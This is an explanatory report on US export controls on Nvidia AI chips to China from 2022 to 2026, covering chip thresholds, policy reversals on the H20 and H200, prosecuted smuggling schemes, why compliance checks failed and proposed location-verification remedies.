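# How Chinese firms obtained restricted AI chips and worked around hardware limits, 2022 to 2026

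## Which AI chips could not be sold to China, and when?

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. AI chips are processors that do the arithmetic behind systems such as chatbots, and Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the best ones. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the controls aim to limit the computing power that companies headquartered in China can obtain for military and civilian frontier AI models. Chinese companies still built large models, using chips imported legally before a rule covered them, smuggled chips, chips in data centres abroad, and a growing number of Chinese chips.

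The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. A restricted chip is one that nobody may export to China without a BIS licence under the rules in force at the time. The date matters because several chips became unlawful to sell from one month to the next. For most of the period, the licence requirement was in practice a ban, because BIS reviewed applications for China with a presumption of denial. The rules also cover Nvidia's chips, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes outside the United States, because American law claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology or software.

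### What an AI chip does

A large language model is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters. Training sets those numbers, and inference means running the finished model for users. Both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and an AI chip is fast because it does thousands of multiplications at once. A chip's usefulness depends largely on four properties.

A chip's computing speed is the number of operations it performs per second, which depends on how many bits each number takes up. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Speed matters most in training, which requires so much arithmetic that it can occupy a cluster for months.

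Memory size limits how much of a model one chip can hold. A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes (GB), too much for one H100, which has 80 GB. The later H200 has 141 GB, so it could hold the model but would have almost no room left for the user's text.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip reads its own memory. A language model produces text one word fragment, or token, at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the parameters again. Suppose a model fills 60 GB. An H100 reads about 3,350 GB per second, so it can go through the model some 56 times a second, and a single user gets at most about 56 tokens per second however fast the arithmetic is. (Operators serve many users at once so that each reading does more work, which shifts part of the load back onto computing speed.)

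Interconnect means the links that carry data between chips. Training a large model can take thousands of chips, which have to exchange partial results at every step. If the links are slow, the chips sit idle while the data travels.

### October 2022: a limit with two conditions

The controls on Nvidia began in late August 2022, when the US government told the company by letter that it would need a licence to send China the A100, then its standard data-centre chip, or the forthcoming H100. BIS followed with a general rule on 7 October.

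Under that rule, a chip needed a licence only if it met both of two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, had to be at least 4,800, and its links to other chips had to carry at least 600 GB per second. The A100 narrowly met both. It could perform 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives 624 × 8 = 4,992, and its links carried exactly 600 GB per second.

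Nvidia therefore had to reduce only one of the two numbers to sell in China again, and it chose interconnect speed. The A800, released in November 2022, was an A100 with its interconnect cut to 400 GB per second. The H800, released in spring 2023, was an H100 with its interconnect cut from 900 to 400 GB per second. Both chips kept the original's memory and its computing speed in the formats that matter for AI. For most of a year, Chinese companies could lawfully buy a chip that matched Nvidia's best in AI computing speed but had a slower interconnect.

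### October 2023: processing performance and density

BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the interconnect condition. The new rule measured a chip first by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

A chip's TPP is the highest value across all the number formats it supports. For the H100, 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second times 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The 16-bit figure is almost the same (989 × 16), since multiplying by bit length is meant to ensure that a designer gains nothing by quoting a different format. The rule does not count the doubled speeds that Nvidia often advertises, which assume that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero.

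The second measure was performance density, which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a designer could have split one large chip into several small ones, each under the TPP limit, and the buyer could have combined them in a server. An H100 covers 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4.

A data-centre chip now fell under the full licence requirement if its TPP reached 4,800, or if its TPP reached 1,600 and its density reached 5.92. The A800 and H800 both met the 4,800 threshold. Exporters could ship chips in a lower tier if they notified BIS in advance and the agency did not object. This tier covered chips below the full-licence thresholds with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. BIS also extended the licence requirement to more countries, and to companies headquartered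 in China wherever they took delivery.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fits these limits so closely that its designers must have worked from them. The technology journalist Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, describes it as specially designed to meet the US limits. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and 296 × 8 gives a TPP of about 2,370, just under 2,400. Because that is still above 1,600, a density of 3.2 or more would have required notice. If the chip is the same size as the H100, its density is about 2.9, so the H20 fell outside both tiers.

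The limits did not cover memory bandwidth, though, and no longer covered interconnect bandwidth. The H20 was a poor chip for training but a good one for inference. It has 15% of the H100's computing speed, but more and faster memory and the full 900 GB per second of interconnect bandwidth. With the 60 GB model above, it could give a single user about 67 tokens per second, compared with 56 for the H100.

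The table gives commonly listed specifications, rounded, for the versions that Nvidia builds into its own server boards. Speeds are for 8-bit numbers.

| Chip | Speed (trillion operations/s) | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect | When sales to China needed a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 600 GB/s | From August 2022 (letter), October 2022 (rule) |
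| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 400 GB/s | From October 2023 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s | From August 2022 (letter), October 2022 (rule) |
| H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s | From October 2023 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s | From April 2025; government promised licences in July 2025 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | From its launch; case-by-case review since January 2026 |
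| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | up to 192 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 1,800 GB/s | From its launch |

### The H20: restricted, released and refused

*Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, estimates that Nvidia earned $12–15 billion from the H20 in 2024, on sales of hundreds of thousands of chips. Demand rose again in January 2025, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released models nearly as capable as the best American ones and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent hurried to buy H20s to run them.

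In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted the world's countries into tiers for chip exports. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS did not formally remove most of it until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. The controls on China stayed in force throughout and became stricter for the H20.

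On 9 April 2025 the government informed Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence. The requirement also covered any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or its interconnect, the two properties that the 2023 formula had left alone. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in that quarter before the requirement, a further $2.5 billion that it could not ship, and a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. (Brookings gives $5.5 billion for the charge, which was the company's first estimate.)

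Three months later the Commerce Department reversed itself and said it would grant the licences. In August President Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and said the government would take 15% of the revenue. By then the obstacle was the Chinese authorities, who told AI companies not to buy the chip, citing security concerns. Nvidia stopped making it. According to Brookings, the reversal led to no sales. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Nvidia's quarterly sales to customers with a Chinese billing address, including products outside the controls, were $2.8 billion, down from $3.7 billion a year earlier.

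### The H200: licensed, and then mostly stuck

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 BIS changed its policy to review applications one by one, without the presumption of denial, for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB per second. The H200 is under both limits, and the newer B200 exceeds both. In April 2025 the government had stopped sales of a chip with a TPP of about 2,370, and nine months later it would consider sales of one with more than six times that TPP.

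The terms included a 25% tariff, which the United States collected by routing the chips through its territory on their way from Taiwan to China, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Three unnamed people told The Information that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff to hurry the approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

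Hardly any H200 chips shipped to China at first. The newsletter writer Jordamøn reports in *Two Can Play at That Game* (2026) that Chinese customs officers were told in January to block H200 imports, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in April that Nvidia had no revenue from H200 sales to China. A newsletter is weak evidence for either claim, but Brookings also found no sales as of mid-May. In July, Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", as quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

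Larger deliveries began in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received H200s under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. Most of each company's US allowance, which James understands to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China for the following quarter.

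That forecast proved too low. In November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, to which the H200 belongs, in the quarter to 25 October. So Lutnick's statement no longer holds, though the sum is only about 2% of the $107.6 billion Nvidia took in from data centres worldwide that quarter. Kress added, without giving a reason, that shipments had stopped and that Nvidia had no current plans for more.

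The number of H200s that reached Chinese data centres is much less certain. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people who told Reuters that about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, and one who said that several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. The first number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If $2.4 billion had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of an H200's normal price. Either the stockpile is smaller, or much of it came through sales that Nvidia did not count as licensed exports to China in that quarter. Jordamøn reports that the American terms required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing wanted companies to use Nvidia chips only in their overseas operations. US export law treats Hong Kong as part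 of China, but Chinese customs treats it as outside the mainland, so the chips may have collected there because it was the only place acceptable to both governments.

In early December 2026, a Chinese company could still lawfully buy an H200 if both governments agreed, but Nvidia was not shipping any. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Congress was close to barring sales of Blackwell chips, the B200's generation, for at least 18 months, while leaving the H200 open to case-by-case licences.

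Beijing has explained little of this beyond its security concerns about the H20. Brookings infers that officials accept somewhat weaker models now to build a domestic chip industry for later, and that the H20 episode taught them not to rely on a product that Washington might withdraw again. Its claim that Chinese companies can do without American chips is less well supported, because those companies kept trying to buy them. In July, The Information reported, according to AsiaOne, that officials were ready to let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but wanted them to favour Chinese processors for inference. This supports the inference that Beijing is protecting its chip industry, since it would admit foreign chips mainly for the work in which domestic ones are weakest.

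### Four ways to get computing power

The rules left Chinese companies with four sources of computing power, and they differ in law as well as in scale.

Chinese firms bought some chips lawfully, sometimes stockpiling them ahead of a new rule. The A800, H800 and H20 were all legal to export when Chinese buyers ordered them in bulk, and the buyers did not have to return them when later rules restricted those chips. Chinese firms continue to buy weaker chips. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export limits, at a total list price of over $35 billion.

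Smuggling means bringing restricted chips into China without the required US licence. It usually depends on diversion, where chips sold to a permitted buyer go to a forbidden destination instead. Once in China, the chips enter a grey market, where Chinese law generally allows trading them if someone has paid the import duties.

Chinese customers can use the chips remotely, without bringing them into China, by renting time on them in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. American rules left most remote access unrestricted until a BIS rule of November 2026 required licences for large arrangements.

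The last source is Chinese chips, above all Huawei's Ascend line. One company may use several of these sources at once. ByteDance has bought Nvidia chips under licence, has reportedly rented others in South-East Asia and, according to Jordamøn, has placed bulk orders for Ascends.

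## How did restricted chips leave the legal supply chain?

An Nvidia chip usually changes owner several times before anyone uses it. Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips to server makers such as Lenovo, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Super Micro. The chips often come mounted on baseboards, circuit boards that connect up to eight chips. The server makers build complete servers and sell them directly to large customers, or to distributors and smaller resellers. The last owner is typically a company that runs a data centre, and the end user may be another company that rents the servers.

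The licence requirement depends on where a chip goes and who will use it. A server maker doesn't need a licence to sell H100s to an American company in Texas. For most of the period, it also didn't need one to ship them to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the buyer had its headquarters in China.

Diversion therefore took two steps. Someone bought the chips by giving false information about who would use them, and someone then moved them to China without a licence. In most of the American prosecutions, the false information went to a server maker or distributor, and the chips left the legal supply chain at a warehouse or while with a freight forwarder, a firm that arranges transport for others. Chips can also disappear after delivery to a foreign buyer. Prosecutors allege that this happened in the Super Micro case and that inspectors counted dummy servers.

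Most of the detail comes from criminal cases, and the evidence in them varies in strength. A complaint is an investigator's sworn accusation. An indictment means a grand jury, which normally hears only the prosecution, found enough evidence for a trial. The Hao Global case has two guilty pleas, so its central facts are admitted. Most of the other cases still rest on allegations.

### Small consignments

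Individual chips can fit in a suitcase. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024 that a Chinese student had flown home from Singapore with six Nvidia chips in his luggage and received $100 for carrying each one. But an eight-chip server can weigh 130 kg, and people moving hundreds of chips sent them as freight.

ALX Solutions, a small Californian company, allegedly sent restricted AI chips to China for almost three years. In August 2025 federal agents arrested two Chinese nationals, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, whom the US Department of Justice accuses of knowingly exporting chips worth tens of millions of dollars. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes the goods as hundreds of H100s. Tom's Hardware reports that export records list a shipment in December 2024 and at least 20 earlier ones, all to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia.

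According to the charges, the supposed customers never paid ALX. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million in January 2024. This is probably the prosecutors' best evidence, since a freight forwarder has little use for AI chips and a real buyer would normally have paid for them. The export papers appeared valid when the goods left because neither destination required a licence at the time, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). To detect the scheme, an official would have had to compare the papers with the company's bank records.

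### False end users

A buyer ordering hundreds of servers needs to name a convincing end user, because the seller's compliance staff will ask who it is. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an alleged attempt that failed at this step. In May 2023, Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong and two Americans, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, allegedly began planning to buy servers from a Californian hardware company in the name of Thai firms and send them on to China. In October, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, including 600 with chips that needed a licence for export to China. He signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going there, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

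In an email about the seller's compliance review, English then asked the seller to copy in Zheng and Kelly. The seller replied that Zheng's company was in China, and that it was odd that nobody from the Thai firm was on the email. The chip's manufacturer tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale fell through. In April English approached the same seller in the name of a second Thai firm, ordered 500 more servers and signed another end-user certificate. That deal also failed, so the case includes no completed delivery.

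The group's messages are relevant to intent, which prosecutors have to prove. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the three used a WhatsApp group called "GPU Partnership" to discuss prices in China and ways to convince compliance teams that the users were in Thailand. When Kelly mentioned Chinese customers in a draft message to possible partners, Zheng told him to remove every reference to China because such references would attract the US government's attention.

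An estate agency in Tampa, Florida, allegedly served as a front for smuggling Nvidia chips to China. Gerut (2025), in *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*, reports that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li controlled the agency, Janford Realtor, which never took part in a property deal. They and a third man, Jing Chen, allegedly found customers in China and ordered chips through Janford. One supplier was Brian Raymond, whose Alabama company was licensed to distribute Nvidia's products, according to the indictment. Prosecutors say 400 A100s reached China in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. Agents stopped two further shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 H200s.

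Nvidia relies on its distributors to find out who the buyer is. If the charge against Raymond is true, a person whose job included that check was part of the scheme rather than deceived by it, so better forms would not have helped.

### Relabelling: the Hao Global case

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million of the funding came from China by wire transfer.

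The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, reconstructed the purchases from court documents. Hsu agreed to buy over 7,000 chips from Lenovo. He began in October 2024 with 60 H100 baseboards for $10.8 million, or about $22,500 per chip if every board held eight. He told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong.

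For the second order, Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong, wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 300 baseboards. The full order, worth $55.6 million, was for 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. This time Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. BIS agents detained the first chips when he tried to export them through Atlanta in February.

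Hsu then turned to a group of warehouses around New York. Investigators allege that Fanyue Gong, the owner of a small IT company, used a group chat to direct workers there. The workers opened the shipments and covered Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels for a nonexistent brand, "SANDKYAN". Investigators found five such consignments. Prosecutors say the group declared the chips as "adapters" and exported them to Canada, from where they probably went on to China. A vendor in Massachusetts also supplied pallets on two occasions.

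In May 2025 agents learned of pallets of chips in a New Jersey warehouse. They sent in an undercover officer and then quietly removed the chips. The smugglers apparently thought the chips had been stolen, and a person linked to Fortune Global offered the undercover officer $1 million for their return. Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing data-centre company, allegedly organised a team to inspect the goods first. According to the Justice Department, he also agreed to tell the inspectors not to say that the chips were going to China. The team compared the relabelled boards with photographs of the original labels, and an associate paid the money into a government-controlled account. When three lorries came to collect the chips, the agents detained them.

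The $160 million includes chips that agents intercepted, so the value that reached China was lower. The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash during the whole operation.

Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty. In June 2026 the judge delayed their trial and dropped his demand that prosecutors produce White House communications about the decision to allow H200 sales, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). President Trump had announced that decision in December 2025, on the same day the Justice Department revealed the case. The new policy does not make the earlier exports lawful, because they lacked the licence required at the time.

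### Transit through South-East Asia

Shipping chips through a third country lets the exporter list a permitted destination on the US paperwork. The chips then leave for China from a port without US customs officers. ALX and the Tampa group allegedly used this method. The largest such case outside the Super Micro prosecution concerns Earthmade Computer, a server business near Los Angeles.

A grand jury indicted Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade, on 29 September 2026, and agents arrested him two days later. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that Lui and others allegedly bought more than $300 million of restricted servers in 2023 and 2024 and sent them through Malaysia and Singapore to China, using documents that named permitted end users. Two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade over $176 million between January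 and October 2024. In one transaction, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and shipped them to Kuala Lumpur. A co-conspirator allegedly later told a Malaysian official that they had gone on to a buyer in China.

If prosecutors can prove that last statement, it is unusually direct evidence of the second leg, which investigators otherwise have to infer from payments. It is less clear who the buyers were. In the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), an FBI official says that Lui allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government, but Kovar's account of the indictment mentions only a buyer based in China.

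According to EconoTimes, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in August 2026, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with B300 chips had entered China. The B300 is a more powerful version of the B200, which the United States has never licensed for China, so this trade would have continued after Washington began to allow H200 sales.

Trade records provide evidence independent of prosecutors. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, analysed South-East Asian trade data, Chinese government records and corporate data. It identified 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is slightly less than Lui allegedly paid for one server.

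C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly, so its method finds traders who declared what they were shipping and would miss the chips that Gong's group sent to Canada as "adapters". C4ADS considers its figures almost certainly too low, and Hsu's first purchase, which alone cost $10.8 million, supports this. A trade record is also weaker evidence of an offence than a guilty plea, and C4ADS says only that the chips "likely" reached Chinese users. The study is more useful as a guide to routes. None of the American cases described here ran through Vietnam or India, which suggests that prosecutors have seen only part of the traffic.

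The first leg has since become harder. EconoTimes reports that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The exemption could be a weak point, because Hao Global, Janford and Earthmade were all American companies. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) says CBS News found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips on to firms in South-East Asia. The exemption would cover these companies if officials go by a buyer's own address, but not if they go by its parent's.

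### Where the cases stand

The table gives the legal position as last reported. The maximum terms are statutory limits, and actual sentences are usually much shorter.

| Defendants | Period of the conduct | Legal position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and Yang (ALX Solutions) | October 2022 to July 2025 | Complaint, August 2025; up to 20 years | US Department of Justice |
| Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen (Janford Realtor) | September 2023 to November 2025 | Indictment, November 2025; up to 20 years for evading the export controls | Gerut, US Department of Justice |
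| Zheng, Kelly and English | From May 2023 | Complaints, March 2026; Zheng in custody in May | Gerut |
| Hsu and Hao Global | October 2024 to May 2025 | Guilty pleas, October 2025; up to 10 years for Hsu, with sentencing set for 18 February 2026 | US Department of Justice |
| Gong and Yuan | To May 2025 | Not guilty pleas; trial delayed in June 2026 | The Wire China, Bloomberg Law |
| Lui (Earthmade Computer) | 2023 to 2024 | Indictment, September 2026; up to 20 years on each conspiracy charge | Kovar |

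Covering Katy News, a local outlet, reported that Hsu may receive a reduced sentence because he has agreed to cooperate with the authorities. EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five American prosecutions, including the Super Micro case, and mentions judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence. It does not say which defendants the judgments and ruling concern, so they cannot settle any of the allegations in the table.

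### Why the checks failed

BIS relies on sellers to do most of the checking. According to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, BIS requires exporters to trace end users down the supply chain, and its recent guidance lists warning signs to look for in resellers and distributors, but it does not enforce this consistently. Sellers often depend on a certificate that the buyer signs. English allegedly signed two false certificates, and Hsu deceived Lenovo about the end user at least twice.

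Each resale weakens the check on the final buyer. In the Hao Global case, Nvidia dealt with Lenovo, and Lenovo dealt with Hsu. Behind Hsu was Fortune Global, which The Wire China believes is controlled by a logistics company in Shenzhen, and the payments came through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan. Lenovo said it was a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity and paperwork, and the court documents contain no indication that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked whether Lenovo should have done better due diligence. The question is reasonable, because Hao Global was a shell company that had agreed to buy $160 million of chips.

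Sellers also have little to gain by checking their customers more closely. The Californian company that questioned English's order lost a $170 million sale. In May 2026 Gerut reported that BIS had announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over the previous 12 months for semiconductor technology that went to China illegally. Most of the money came from Applied Materials, over chipmaking equipment, and Cadence, over chip-design technology. Applied Materials had to pay $252 million for shipments worth $126 million. A comparable fine for a server maker would give the industry a much stronger reason to investigate its customers.

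Nvidia says it works with its partners to keep sales within the rules, and that smuggled systems are a poor investment because it will not service or repair them. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that US officials see gaps in the company's own due diligence. EconoTimes reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced a new compliance officer who would report to the chief executive and the board.

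BIS has few people to check what sellers and buyers tell it. When most of these schemes began, it had one export control officer abroad for all of South-East Asia and Australia, according to the think tank CNAS. The Wire China reports that BIS has steadily lost employees since the start of 2025, including two officials working on China's technology whom the administration forced out.

Gerut reports that Congress approved an additional $44 million for the agency, along with new export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. The administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for the 2027 fiscal year, which would double the workforce. More staff will take time to produce results because most investigations last years. For example, Earthmade's alleged shipments ended in 2024, and the indictment came in September 2026.

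Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that some smuggling will always continue because the cost of eliminating it would be too high.

### Proposed remedies

Some proposals would check where chips are instead of relying on the buyer's word. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would require restricted chips to have a way to verify their location, and would require sellers to tell BIS if they learned that chips had been diverted. The bill was still pending in May 2026, according to Gerut. Nvidia already offers optional software that reports a chip's status, but the operator installs it and can remove it.

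A harder check to evade uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the time this takes limits how far away the chip can be. A smuggler could cheat by putting a relay in a permitted country and forwarding the messages by optical fibre to a chip in China. The relay adds delay, but the server has to tolerate some delay anyway, because honest replies also vary. If the server accepts replies up to a time T, and the fastest honest reply takes T_min, the smuggler can hide the chip at a distance of about

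d = c × (T − T_min) / 2

where c is the speed of light in fibre, about 200,000 km per second. Each millisecond of tolerance therefore hides about 100 km.

*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes building a 5G radio into the chip's package, so that the reply no longer passes through the owner's computers. In simulations, ordinary 5G needed a tolerance of about 39 milliseconds, which could hide a chip almost 4,000 km away. A low-delay version of 5G reduced this to 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 km. That would be precise enough to distinguish Malaysia, more than 1,000 km from mainland China, from China itself, but not Hanoi, less than 150 km from the Chinese border. The simulations included only one device on an otherwise idle cell. The system would need new chips and a private 5G cell at every site, so it could not locate chips that have already been smuggled.

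Under the same proposal, a chip would stop computing if it failed to renew a short-lived permit. The Decoder reports that Nvidia opposes such hardware kill switches, arguing that hackers could exploit them. This argument is weaker against a system that only reports a chip's location, though that could also reduce Nvidia's sales. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned the company over possible tracking functions in the H20.

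Requiring that BIS be notified of every resale would need no new hardware and would give investigators a list of owners to follow. C4ADS recommends something similar, with stricter checks on intermediaries and verification of end users after the sale. But the rule would depend on people filing honestly, and Hsu would presumably have lied on that form too. Grunewald points to a 2025 bill that would encourage people to report violations, and he wants BIS to be able to pay them a share of the penalty. He says the person who reported the Hao Global scheme received no reward.

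## What do the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases allege?

The largest American case concerns Super Micro, a California server maker, and about $2.5 billion in suspect purchases. Prosecutors accuse one of the company's co-founders, whereas in the schemes described so far, outsiders deceived a server maker or allegedly tried to. In December 2026 prosecutors connected the case to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud-computing company that the US government had been investigating since 2024.

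One defendant has pleaded guilty. Nearly everything else is an accusation, or comes from journalists who relied on documents and unnamed people.

### The March 2026 indictment

In March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors called a "fixer". Prosecutors referred to Super Micro only as a "U.S. Manufacturer", but the press identified it immediately. Liaw left the board within days, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026).

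The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged method. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives at a South-East Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Neither Super Micro nor the defendants had a licence to export the servers to China.

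Super Micro's compliance staff had to approve the sales, so the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly gave them false documents showing Company-1 as the end user. Liaw also pressed staff who questioned suspicious orders to "speed up their compliance review", according to AP's *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026). Compliance staff rely on their company's salespeople for much of what they know about a customer, so if one of the most senior salespeople was lying, as prosecutors claim, they had little reliable information.

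Prosecutors gave two sums in March that press reports often merge. They said Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million of them were diverted to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They also said "massive quantities" reached China over the whole period but gave no total. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a scheme to divert more than $2.5 billion of servers. That may well have been the aim, but the March announcement gives $2.5 billion only as the value of what Company-1 bought. Any estimate of total smuggling depends heavily on which sum it uses.

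The lower sum, $510 million, is more than three times the value of all the chips that Hsu and his associates exported or tried to export over about eight months, and these servers moved in roughly three weeks. It would buy about 1,800 servers at the price Lui allegedly paid, about $280,000 each.

The Justice Department did not explain the rush in its announcement. One possibility is the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of South-East Asia from 15 May 2025. The Trump administration dropped the rule only days before that date, so a smuggler in April would have expected moving chips through the region to become much harder.

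### Dummy servers

If a seller doubts a customer, it can visit to check that the servers are there. To pass these checks, the defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas. Super Micro audited Company-1's purchases in August 2025, and prosecutors say the auditors were shown replicas in a rented warehouse after the real servers had left for China.

The Commerce Department later arranged its own inspection, and Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for it. They unpacked the replicas, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers on the machines and boxes, and repacked the machines in Super Micro's boxes. The warehouse's surveillance cameras recorded them, and the Justice Department published stills from the footage.

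The recordings are probably the best public evidence in the case, because they do not depend on a witness's memory or on how a jury reads a message. There is no obvious innocent reason to put serial numbers on machines that don't work. But the stills show only that someone prepared to mislead an inspector. To prove where the real servers went, prosecutors need other evidence, such as encrypted messages in which the defendants allegedly discussed quantities and delivery locations in China. The Justice Department calls the second staging an "attempt" to pass the inspection and does not say whether it fooled the officials.

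Replicas can fool an inspector who counts boxes and reads serial numbers, because those steps check only the packaging. Inspectors can't switch on thousands of AI servers in an ordinary warehouse, which has far too little power and cooling. But keeping the servers in a warehouse was itself a warning sign. AI servers lose value quickly as newer chips come out, so a real cloud company would have little reason to spend billions of dollars on them and leave them in boxes. The location checks that some researchers propose would avoid the problem, because a replica has no working chip to respond to them.

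### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, which rents out computing power, has existed only since 2023. It imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing about 136,000 chips, or roughly $34,000 per chip. Lui allegedly paid a similar amount per chip for complete servers.

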